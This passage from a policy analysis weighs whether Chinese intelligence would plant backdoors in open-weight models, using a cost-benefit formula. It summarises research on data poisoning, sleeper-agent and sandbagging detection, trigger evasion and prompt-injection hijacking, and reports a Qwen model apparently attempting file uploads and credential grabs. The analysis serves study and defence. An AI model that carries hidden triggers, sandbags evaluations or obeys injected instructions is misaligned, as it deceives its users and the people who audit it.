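Chinese commentators nevertheless write as if open models earn China goodwill. The day before Xi's speech in Shanghai, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that China wanted to explore "another order" by building an open-source AI ecosystem with other countries (Lim and Wen, 2026, *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world*). If officials also believe that open models earn goodwill, their belief matters more for deterrence than how much goodwill there is. An official who overestimates how much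 foreigners like Chinese AI will also overestimate the damage from a scandal, and so be more cautious than the facts justify.

A proven backdoor would probably destroy most of whatever goodwill the models have earned. People can change their opinion of China quickly, even if their companies need months to replace their software.

### Influence over standards

Habit gives China some influence over technical standards even among people who feel no goodwill towards it. In February 2026, 69 percent of the new derivatives that Lambert and Brand tracked were built on Qwen. Developers who start with Qwen learn its formats and write tools for it, which other developers can then use. Luong warns that American firms risk losing the ability to set technical standards and norms for AI as Chinese models spread.

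DeepSeek has tried to extend this influence to hardware. In August 2025 it released a model in an unfamiliar data format that it said was for the next generation of Chinese chips. According to Sharma, chips from eight Chinese companies could run DeepSeek's latest model the day it came out in spring 2026. She thinks an ecosystem like Nvidia's could eventually grow around such models. But engineers still need only days to adapt a Chinese model to American chips, so she doesn't consider any Chinese model a standard yet.

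A backdoor would probably damage this influence more slowly than it would damage goodwill, except where the standards concern AI security. Engineers can check how a data format works without trusting the company that invented it, and other labs could keep using the format in clean models. But fewer developers would choose Qwen for new projects, and over time they would stop writing tools for it. Even without a backdoor scandal, Meta's share of new derivatives fell from 44 percent in August 2024 to 11 percent in February 2026.

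### Dependency on the next release

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that China doesn't need backdoors to gain power from its models. She starts with telecommunications, where Chinese state lenders financed networks that poorer countries could not otherwise afford. In 2006, the equipment maker ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it later split a follow-on contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some. Sharma concludes that China's power came from "being the supplier everyone must return to".

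Sharma argues that this parallel holds for open weights, even though users can copy and keep the files, because they will still depend on the next release and on products and services that go with the model. Alibaba uses Qwen to attract customers to its cloud business. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement. Huawei has promised courses for 300,000 Pakistanis and 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa, who will presumably become most familiar with Huawei's technology. A country that relied on Chinese models, cloud services and engineers trained on Chinese products would find it harder to refuse Beijing a favour.

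An unnamed lawyer at an international firm in China went further, telling Nikkei Asia that open-source AI is "probably becoming China's new chokehold, alongside rare earths". The comparison is a stretch, because a factory that runs out of a mineral has to stop production, while a downloaded model works just as well after China stops publishing new ones. Its user falls behind only gradually, as other people get better models.

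Users have also abandoned a leading supplier quickly. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4 percent of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand measured on OpenRouter. By August their share was zero, meaning that no Meta model was among the ten most used. Hugging Face reports that developers stay actively engaged with a new open model for about six weeks on average, and that labs tend to lose share quickly when they stop improving their models.

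This impatience also supports part of Sharma's argument, because users who keep wanting better models need someone to make them. But the supplier doesn't have to be Chinese if another country's labs publish models of similar quality. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the most downloaded by May 2026, with 37.8 million downloads. Users have less choice among the very largest models, where DeepSeek alone has 47 percent of tracked downloads. An organisation that needs a model of that size would find it harder to stop relying on Chinese labs than one that uses a small model to sort its email.

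Sharma accepts that the dependency is shallow today. She calls a ministry that could retrain on an American model next quarter "a shopper". But she worries that adapted models, tools and trained engineers could accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can move them elsewhere. She is probably right that this is the trend to watch. While users can still leave easily, Beijing would lose leverage it has only begun to build if a backdoor were exposed, which gives it a reason not to sabotage the models. If those users later became unable to leave, they might have to tolerate such a scandal.

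But her argument doesn't rule out Beijing having a use for backdoors, because a state can want foreigners to depend on its technology and also want access to their computers.

### Which users would leave?

Some organisations already trust Chinese AI so little that a scandal would change nothing for them. Zhipu's Li Zixuan said that American customers wouldn't accept the company's hosted service. In May 2025, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek because they are Chinese, even if the companies run the published weights on their own servers. Some of these companies fear that the models will write code with hidden security flaws, and he argued that Chinese labs can't fully convince them otherwise without releasing the training data.

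Lambert called his evidence hearsay, and he was working on a competing American open model at the time. Adoption has also grown greatly since then. But if he was right about these companies, Beijing has already lost them as users, and if sabotage were discovered it would lose only the chance to win them over later.

The manufacturers that Baque describes have much more reason to react. "The Chinese cannot spy on you through a model that you host," he told Nikkei Asia, and firms that accept this can use Chinese models without trusting China, as long as they believe that running a model on their own servers makes it safe. A backdoor in the published weights would undermine that belief, because a model that writes code or operates other software could do harm from inside the company's network. These firms chose open weights to protect valuable designs, so they would probably be among the first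 to stop using Chinese models.

Cloud companies might react even faster. The Trump administration was reportedly considering an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Sharma, and proof of a backdoor would greatly increase the legal risk. A few large hosts could remove Chinese models from thousands of products within days. Start-ups that use Qwen through those hosts would then have to switch models or run Qwen themselves, even if the backdoor didn't worry them.

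Buyers who choose on price would be slower to abandon Chinese models. If Indonesian developers always pick the cheapest model, as the Jakarta researcher said, many would keep using a Chinese one until something else cost less. A shop that uses a small Qwen model to sort customer messages has few secrets, and its owner might reasonably decide that a backdoor meant for defence ministries did not threaten him.

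Their governments could respond quite differently. Sharma quotes Malaysians describing Chinese open-weight models as "something you can control", and a backdoor would show that someone else had kept some of that control. Cost would still matter to a poor country with no good alternative, but officials could at least move sensitive work to another model and refuse to build new systems on Chinese ones.

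Chinese models might therefore keep a large share of their downloads after a scandal, even if Beijing lost much of its influence. Hobbyists, automated tests and small businesses would keep downloading cheap models, while cloud hosts, security-conscious companies and governments that wanted independence would be the most likely to stop using Chinese ones. Many organisations in this second group also hold the information that a foreign intelligence service would most want.

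## What would a backdoor in an open-weight model be worth to Chinese intelligence?

A backdoor's value to Chinese intelligence would depend mainly on what the organisations that run the model let it do.

A backdoor's value would also depend on what Chinese intelligence could get by other means. Suppose that secret access to a company is worth 100 units to the MSS, and that hackers could easily get 90 of them by breaking into the company's network. A backdoor would then add only about 10. The *G* that is compared with *p* × *L* should therefore be the gain beyond the best alternative, because that is all Beijing would gain by risking its labs' reputation.

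### What could a compromised model do?

A downloaded model can't send anything to Beijing by itself. On a computer with no outside connection, the text it produces stays on that computer. Kyle Miller, an analyst at CSET, told Nikkei Asia, in an article republished by KrASIA, that if people run a Chinese open model on their own infrastructure, a transfer of their data to Beijing "simply cannot happen". If a ministry used an offline model to translate documents, a trigger could still make the model mistranslate a passage, but Chinese intelligence would learn nothing from the error and might never know it had happened.

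Miller's assurance is too strong once the user connects the model to other software. An agent is a model that can use tools, such as those for reading email, searching files or running commands. If the agent also has internet access, a trigger could make it copy a document to an outside server. The Qwen model that Cohere tested attempted this kind of upload, whatever the reason. Companies can log such attempts and block them by limiting which servers an agent may contact. An operation that collected secrets for years would have to send data out repeatedly, risking exposure each time.

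A model that writes code can do harm without a network connection. Daniel Remler warns in *Red Lines* that code written for a start-up may later end up with a defence contractor. The start-up could run the model on an isolated server and still ship a flawed product. Deleting a model such as Qwen would not remove the flaws from code it had already written. Some of the people affected might not know they were using a Chinese model. Remler notes that the coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf built in models from Zhipu, and that users found Chinese characters in their code.

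There is some evidence that Chinese models write less secure code in politically sensitive settings. A November 2025 report by the American security firm CrowdStrike, cited by Remler, found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50 percent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for an American organisation than for a Chinese one. When the customer was a US defence contractor, the code was 19 percent more likely to be hackable.

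These results are a good reason not to use the models for defence work, but they don't show sabotage. Remler acknowledges that some of the models' political behaviour may emerge from their training data without anyone engineering it, and the same could be true of bad code. A general rise in mistakes would also be of little use to an intelligence service, which would want a flaw it could recognise in a product it could reach, and would need the customer's reviewers to miss it.

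To disrupt a system, a backdoored model would have to be running as an agent with permission to change it. A company might let an agent restart servers or delete old records, and a trigger could make it do so at the worst moment. Security teams have reason to grant especially broad access. In July 2026, Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to KrASIA. Nothing suggests that the model misbehaved, but the case shows that a defender may let a Chinese model see a great deal during an emergency.

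Newer models could also do more damage once they had access. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once in simulations by the security firm Irregular, and coordinated operations across several machines. Irregular gave the model these tasks openly. A backdoored model would have to start such an attack inside an unfamiliar company without guidance, which is harder. Disruption also yields no information, and victims tend to notice it, so it would be most valuable in a crisis or a war.

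### Would a planted trigger work?

The best-known evidence that backdoors are feasible is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the American AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and university researchers. The study examines an outsider who slips documents into the text from which a model learns. Earlier researchers had assumed that such an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the text, which would be impractical for large models because they learn from so much of it.

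The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, and for the two smaller sizes they also varied the amount of clean text. They trained each combination three times, for 72 models in all. They tried to plant a harmless behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger phrase and writes normally otherwise.

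The measure of success was perplexity, which captures how improbable a piece of text is. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had visibly broken down. After training on data that included 250 poisoned documents, models of every size showed a rise of more than 200, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest model was no harder to poison than the smallest, although it had learned from over 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

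Souly and colleagues also planted behaviour closer to what a saboteur might want. They fine-tuned, or further trained, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta on example requests so that it refused harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the total, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still behaved normally without the trigger and usually ignored similar phrases.

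Fedasiuk cites the 250-document result to show how easily someone could compromise a model, and a simple backdoor does take very little poisoned data. But that backdoor made models produce gibberish, which is much simpler than recognising a valuable target and writing a subtle flaw into the target's software. Souly and colleagues don't know whether complex behaviour would need more poisoned data. Their largest model was also less than a hundredth the size of DeepSeek V4. It was bigger than most models people download from Hugging Face, but few of those small models do work that would interest a spy.

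Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. He called a backdoor "theoretically possible" but knew of no documented case. The 2025 study is some evidence against his doubts about reliability, since a simple trigger worked at the end of the first stage of training in every size of model tested. But commercial models are then trained further to make them helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive that.

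Other evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they continued training it on clean text, the trigger gradually became less effective, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. They also cite earlier work in which gibberish backdoors survived later training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another study they cite, backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but those researchers had not planted them during the first stage of training. Corso's doubt is therefore reasonable for a finished commercial model, but it is weak grounds for assuming that a determined state would fail.

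A Chinese intelligence service with a lab's cooperation could plant a backdoor more easily than the outsider in the study, because the lab controls every stage of training and could check whether the trigger still worked before releasing the model. The figure of 250 documents is therefore more useful for judging who else could plant one, such as a criminal group or another country's spies.

### Why would a backdoor be difficult to use?

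Intelligence officers usually choose a target and then look for a way in. With an open-weight model, they would have to plant the backdoor first and hope that the right people downloaded it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy but that much of this use is hard to track. Chinese intelligence would also have trouble tracking it, because downloaded weights don't send data back to the lab. A trigger tied to a certain company's work could leave other users unaffected, but Chinese intelligence still wouldn't know whether that company used the model for anything important.

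The service would also lose control of the model after release. Developers have made well over 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, and each round of additional training might weaken the planted behaviour or change what triggers it. The lab couldn't repair the backdoor in copies that had already been downloaded. It could plant the behaviour again in its next release, but more employees might then have to know about it, and researchers would have another model to examine. Hugging Face reports that developers stay actively engaged with a new model for only about six weeks, so a service that spent a year preparing a backdoor might find that its target had already switched to another model.

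That problem is smaller for flawed software, which may stay in use for years, and for large organisations that are slow to change systems. A government that spends two years building a national system on one model won't drop it after six weeks. But the intelligence service would have to predict which release such a customer would choose.

Chinese institutions, including some that Beijing would least want to expose, use the same models. Remler cites CSET's analysis of procurement data, which shows that the Chinese military is adopting more AI models, particularly from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that some units have begun to use them for intelligence tasks. Researchers at Beihang University, which works closely with the military, have filed patents that use DeepSeek to improve the decisions of drone swarms. A backdoor in those weights could expose Chinese forces as well as foreign users. A narrow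 trigger would reduce this danger, but whoever approved the operation would have to be confident that no foreign service could adapt the trigger.

### What can Chinese intelligence get without a backdoor?

Chinese hackers have already obtained much of what a model backdoor might provide. In February 2024, US agencies and their allies issued an advisory about Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers. The group had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The US agencies judged with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical systems, because its choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage. The hackers were hard to notice because they relied heavily on tools already installed on their victims' networks.

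Salt Typhoon, another Chinese operation, collected information. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had stolen call records from several telecommunications companies and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries described a wider campaign, under way since at least 2021, against telecommunications, government, transport, hotel and military networks. They said the stolen data could help Chinese intelligence track people's communications and movements around the world.

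In the August 2025 advisory, the agencies said the hackers had great success with publicly known flaws and that they had not seen them use any previously unknown ones. A service that can break into telephone companies through unpatched routers has little need to risk Alibaba's reputation by planting a backdoor in its models. Intrusions also let the hackers choose their victims and change their plans as they go, which a trigger planted in an offline model would not.

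AI is also making ordinary intrusions easier. Remler cites an Anthropic report that a probable Chinese hacking group used Anthropic's own model to run an almost fully automated cyber campaign. Chinese intelligence services can use capable models for hacking without tampering with the copies that everyone else downloads.

If a target is willing to use a Chinese developer's hosted service, that service is a better source of data than a backdoor. Fedasiuk gives the example of a start-up that builds an internal coding assistant on DeepSeek's hosted service and sends it pieces of proprietary code with every request. *Red Lines* reports that Chinese developers say they will comply with "lawful" government requests for data even when they store it overseas, and that companies can't appeal such requests to an independent court.

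A provider can also alter a hosted model's answers. Remler points out that users have no technical way to verify that they are getting the advertised model, or that nobody has changed its output on the server. A Chinese provider could give one customer flawed code for an afternoon and then stop, and researchers would have no downloaded file to examine afterwards. Planting the same behaviour in published weights would therefore be a riskier and less precise way to target customers who use Chinese hosted services.

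Another route is agent hijacking, which exploits the models' ordinary security weaknesses. An attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, hoping the agent will obey them instead of its user. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests for this by giving an agent a harmless task and hiding a malicious one in the material it works with. CAISI counts the agent as hijacked if it completes the malicious task.

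In September 2025, CAISI, a centre within NIST, published tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on leading American models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the original R1 tried to leak two-factor login codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models, and that CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's hosted service. Since the fault was in the weights, companies that hosted DeepSeek themselves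 would have had it too.

Newer tests make the gap look less permanent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026) described a test in which agents worked with artificial emails, calendars and documents. The testers selected the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks for each model and type of task, and none of those chosen hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more of these than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. The comparison somewhat favoured the American models, which ran with their companies' additional safeguards, while GLM-5.2 ran as it would on a user's own server. The tailored attacks also covered only one malicious task, so their result is less certain than the one for public attacks.

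American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against each model, and attacks that worked on the more secure models were particularly likely to work on the less secure ones.

Chinese intelligence could exploit these weaknesses without asking a lab to plant anything, and if the attack were noticed, it would look like the work of any competent criminal. It might also learn of some weaknesses early, because rules from 2021 require Chinese companies to report security flaws in network products to the authorities before disclosing them publicly. Remler argues that the labs' close ties to the security services give those services unusual insight into how the models can fail.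 But hijacking works only if the attacker can get the agent to read the attacker's text. This would be difficult if the agent reads nothing from outside its own organisation, whereas a planted trigger might appear in the organisation's normal work.

### How strong is the case for concern?

Neither Remler nor Fedasiuk is convinced that running Chinese models locally removes the danger. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, published in August 2026, Remler concedes that users can inspect open weights and run them on American hardware so that no data goes to China, but he considers this insufficient because the models are so complex. In *Red Lines* he argues that the spread of Chinese models gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

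Remler cites as a precedent the June 2024 US ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department acted because the software had privileged access to users' computers and Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services. It considered this risk unacceptable however well the software worked. A Chinese AI agent that administers a company's servers has similar access, and its developer has similar legal duties. By his reasoning, a government can sensibly restrict a product because of what a foreign state could do with it, without waiting for proof of sabotage.

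Fedasiuk worries that nobody can reliably check what they are installing. He doesn't think even a good certification scheme could guarantee that a mid-sized model was free of backdoors. By his count, more than 15 percent of companies' AI projects rely on open models from public repositories, and each company inherits whatever its model contains. He says no regulation makes anyone responsible for a poisoned model. In July 2025, the security firm Pillar Security disclosed a way to hide malicious instructions in a file format with 1.5 million commonly used files, and Hugging Face declined to classify it as a security problem.

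These arguments suggest that a backdoor has some advantages over an intrusion. Hackers have to break into each organisation separately, and defenders can remove them. Victims would install a compromised model themselves, give it permissions and perhaps pass its code on to customers. The method might also work where the alternatives are weakest, against careful organisations that keep their routers updated and refuse to use Chinese hosted services. Volt Typhoon shows that Chinese operators will prepare access years before they use it, so the lack of an immediate benefit wouldn't necessarily deter them.

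But much of Remler's and Fedasiuk's evidence concerns data sent to hosted services and weaknesses that nobody planted. This evidence supports their advice to buyers and governments, who have to worry about every route into their systems. It also suggests a lower *G*, because a backdoor adds less where easy routes already exist. The extra gain is probably close to zero for routine spying on poorly defended companies. It is likely to be greatest where a well-defended organisation uses a Chinese model to write important software or run its systems, but nobody outside the intelligence services can reliably estimate it in those cases.

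A deliberate backdoor could also become more valuable to Chinese intelligence if Chinese labs continue to make their models harder to hijack, as Zhipu appears to have done with GLM-5.2. Criminals and spies would lose an easy way in, but the backdoor would still work.

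## When would the possible loss outweigh the intelligence gain?

Outsiders can work out how much a backdoor would have to be worth to Chinese intelligence to justify the risk, and how that threshold changes with the chance of exposure, even without a reliable figure for its actual value.

### A simple rule

The comparison of *p* × *L* with *G* treats exposure as a single event. In practice, somebody has to find the backdoor and then show who planted it, and the chance of finding it builds up over the years. A fuller version needs five quantities:

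- *G* is what the backdoor would add to what Chinese intelligence can get by other means.
- *S* is the credibility stake, previously written as *L*.
- *h* is the chance that somebody discovers the backdoor in any one year.
- *T* is the number of years the decision-maker considers.
- *a* is the chance that, after a discovery, investigators can convincingly attribute the backdoor to the state.

The chance that nobody finds the backdoor in *T* years is (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *T* times. Subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that somebody does. Leaving aside who inside the Chinese state would bear the loss, Beijing should leave the model alone if

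*G < a × [1 − (1 − h)^T] × S*

This rule is an illustration. Nobody has measured these quantities, and no public evidence shows that Chinese officials calculate this way.

Suppose that *S* is 100, that Beijing looks ten years ahead, and that investigators would certainly trace a discovered backdoor to the state, so *a* is 1. If *h* is 2 percent, the chance of discovery within ten years is about 18 percent, and the backdoor is worth planting only if *G* is more than about 18. If *h* is 10 percent, the threshold rises to about 65. Halving either *a* or *S* halves these thresholds, to about 9 and 33.

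### Published weights stay available

Beijing can't end the risk by withdrawing a model. The Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen launches Qwen3.8-Flash AI model with lower training costs* reported the release of the weights for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that later tried to upload a file to Beijing. On the day of its release, 26 August, the programmer Simon Willison was already trying compressed copies from another developer, Unsloth (Willison 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Those copies would have survived even if Alibaba had then deleted its own files. When Cohere reported the upload attempt two months later, other companies could test the same weights.

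Investigators can also re-examine the weights as their tools improve. A backdoor that nobody could find in 2026 would still be in the file in 2031, so *h* may well rise over time. If *h* were 2 percent for the first five years and 10 percent for the next five, the chance of discovery over the decade would be about 47 percent, compared with 18 percent if it stayed at 2 percent. An official who approved a backdoor today would be betting that detection will improve slowly, including at foreign intelligence agencies that don't publish their methods.

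Someone still has to look for a backdoor to find it. Developers move on from most models quickly, and testers may do the same. Discovery of a backdoor in a model that few people still used might also harm Beijing less, although it would cast doubt on newer Chinese models.

### How often do testers find planted behaviour?

Researchers can measure how well detection works only when they already know whether a model has a backdoor, so they plant backdoors themselves and check which methods find them. The results vary widely with how much the testers knew and whether anyone was trying to fool them.

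*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a scanner that needs no advance knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner prompts a model with the special markers that normally structure a chat, which can make it repeat fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tests suspicious fragments as possible triggers. A real trigger tends to make the model ignore the rest of the prompt and produce much more predictable output. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

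The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response (88 percent) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Six other models were planted with insecure code, which varies from one answer to the next, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a one-in-four chance of clearing all 13.

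The researchers also tested the scanner only on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. That range covers the small models that make up most downloads, but not the largest ones from DeepSeek or Moonshot. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and a saboteur could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble its trigger. This seems achievable, since Souly and colleagues' backdoored Llama model usually ignored such phrases.

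*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the memorisation step on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise, rather than by a fixed phrase. The model wrote freely 512 times, and only one of the texts had anything to do with the backdoor. Microsoft's full scanner, which wasn't tested, might have done better. But a spy who wanted to target one company's software projects would probably choose a trigger more like this one than like a password.

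Other methods look for traces of a backdoor in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that flagged every backdoor in a set of small fine-tuned models without using the trigger. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained with a different setting. After a correction, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that run. But the threshold for Qwen models rested on only one clean example. The method measures how fine-tuning changed a model, so it suits an auditor checking a stranger's modified copy. It would be harder to use if Alibaba had planted the backdoor before releasing the model, because outsiders would have no clean original to compare it with.

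Clean models can also look suspicious. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a blind trial in which another scanner, tested on three backdoored and five clean models, rated clean models "suspicious". The scanner had also raised a false alarm during development, over a harmless tutorial on a common way of encoding data. If scanners often flag clean models, Beijing can more easily dismiss a correct detection as another mistake.

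Testers can also search for a trigger through conversation alone. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six fine-tuned models by feeding each model's output back to it as the next prompt. This succeeded in 2.16 percent of attempts, compared with 0.83 percent when the researchers repeated a prompt. Both methods failed on one of the models. On clean models, feeding back the output produced two false alarms in 1,185 attempts, and repeating the prompt produced none in 1,200. A low success rate can still be useful because testers can make thousands of attempts, but more attempts won't help much if the model almost never produces the trigger on its own.

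Researchers get much better results when they already know about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by researchers at Inria in Paris, examined the internal workings of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers could distinguish prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but they already had the triggers. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms, but it tested only one model, which was already known to have a backdoor. Neither result is good evidence of how often an auditor would find an unknown backdoor.

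The test most like a hunt for a state's backdoor was a contest between two teams. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models. Two secretly underperformed on some tests, or "sandbagged", unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team could give any model odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

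The investigators, or blue team, knew what kind of behaviour to look for but not which models had it. In up to 160 person-hours, they classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly flagging all three normal ones. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right, slightly worse than the average from coin tosses.

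Taylor and colleagues warn that they used too few models, and only one blue team, to estimate a reliable detection rate. Their test also differs from a backdoor because the password restored good performance instead of triggering bad behaviour. Even so, their setup matches a malicious developer trying to deceive evaluators, and a lab working with the MSS would have more control over training than the red team had.

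The second phase also showed that removing planted behaviour can be easier than detecting it. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored its full performance. If users could remove backdoors this way, *G* would fall even if *h* stayed the same. But Microsoft notes that backdoors in earlier Anthropic experiments survived several kinds of safety training.

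Each time spies use a backdoor, they create another chance for it to be discovered. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal signals to predict when it is about to misbehave. In backdoored models that Anthropic had made, the probes distinguished bad behaviour from normal behaviour almost perfectly, without any information about the trigger. In the contest, a probe correctly identified one sandbagging model, but the red team's odd habits also caused false alarms. A company would have to run such probes continuously, and they would be more likely to catch a backdoor that spies use every week than one saved for a crisis.

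Testers can easily miss rare behaviour even when there is no deception. Constantin (2026) reported in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* that when Cohere gave Qwen the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. At the rate Cohere measured, a tester who watched 10,000 calls would have had less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing an upload attempt.

These studies aren't enough to calculate *h*, which also depends on how many people look and how hard. A reasonable guess is that a fixed trigger with a fixed response in a small, popular model would face a yearly risk of discovery well above 10 percent, at least if people regularly used Microsoft's scanner. The evidence is much weaker for a context-dependent trigger that a lab planted in one of its largest models, because none of these studies tested a method on such a model. A yearly risk of 2 percent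 or less is plausible in that case.

### Could anyone prove who planted it?

Doubt about intent lowers *a*, and with it Beijing's expected loss. Constantin reports that when Cohere gave Qwen the start of a network command, 23 to 36 percent of the completions used an address from which cloud servers get temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to grab credentials, but The Indian Express quoted its co-founder Ivan Zhang as saying it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation". The culprit is even less certain when the backdoor is in a modified copy of a model. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear used ten poisoned examples to make an open-weight model write exploitable code, in about an hour and for less than $100.

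Better detection can't fully make up for weak attribution. Even if discovery were certain, the expected loss could not exceed *a* × *S*. If Beijing thought it could avoid blame three times out of four, a backdoor worth 30 would be attractive no matter how good scanners became. Proof of Beijing's involvement might instead come from a defector or a leaked order, and that risk would grow with the number of people at the lab who knew about the backdoor.

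Investigators also need a specific finding before they can blame anyone. *Distill to Detect* (2026) counts an audit as successful only if the auditor names the exact hidden preference, such as one for Fanta, rather than just reporting that the model seems biased. Finding political loyalties could be harder still. Some of the 56 test models in *AuditBench* (2026) have secret geopolitical loyalties, and the paper found that AI investigators don't always effectively use a tool that can point them to the right answer.

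### Which assumptions reverse the answer?

Suppose a backdoor would be worth 30 to Chinese intelligence. In the first case in the table, Beijing should leave the model alone. The later cases use different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Threshold for *G* | Is a gain of 30 worth the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| *S* = 100, *T* = 10, *a* = 1, *h* = 10% | 65 | No |
| Same, but *h* = 2% | 18 | Yes |
| Same, but *T* = 3 | 27 | Yes |
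| Same, but *a* = 0.5 | 33 | No, but only just |
| Same, but *S* = 50 | 33 | No, but only just |
| Same, but *a* = 0.5 and *S* = 50 | 16 | Yes |

With *a* at 1 and the other starting values unchanged, a gain of 30 stops being worth the risk once *h* reaches about 3.5 percent. If *a* is 0.5, *h* has to reach nearly 9 percent. The size of the gain matters just as much. In every row of the table, a gain of 5 would not justify the risk, while a gain of 70 would. Beijing's stake is therefore a much better reason to expect restraint in routine spying, where a backdoor adds little, than in spying on a few exceptionally valuable targets.

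A narrowly aimed backdoor may be harder to find, which lowers *h*, but easier to attribute, which raises *a*. If the trigger were the name of an American missile project, few people would believe that a careless engineer or an ordinary criminal had planted it. With *h* at 2 percent and *a* at 0.9, the threshold is about 16. A cruder backdoor with *h* at 10 percent and *a* at 0.3 has a threshold of about 20, so narrow aim might help Beijing less than the lower *h* suggests.

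The rule assumes that Chinese intelligence gets the whole gain before anyone finds the backdoor. That fits the theft of a design in the first month, since exposure years later wouldn't undo it. An official who expected to retire in three years might ignore any later scandal, which is why the threshold falls to 27 when *T* is 3. The assumption doesn't fit access that Beijing was saving for a war, because someone might find the backdoor first. With a 10 percent yearly risk of discovery, a backdoor would have only about a 35 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. Its value in a war ten years away would have to be about 187 to justify the risk, almost three times the usual threshold. Many targets would probably have replaced the model by then.

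Beijing could also lose something if sabotage were discovered but nobody could attribute it. If that loss were 20, with *h* at 10 percent and *a* at 0.5, the threshold would rise from 33 to 39. But suspicion deters sabotage only if sabotage would increase it. Some organisations already couldn't use Qwen for branding or compliance reasons, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, and Beijing would lose them as users even if every Chinese model were free of sabotage.

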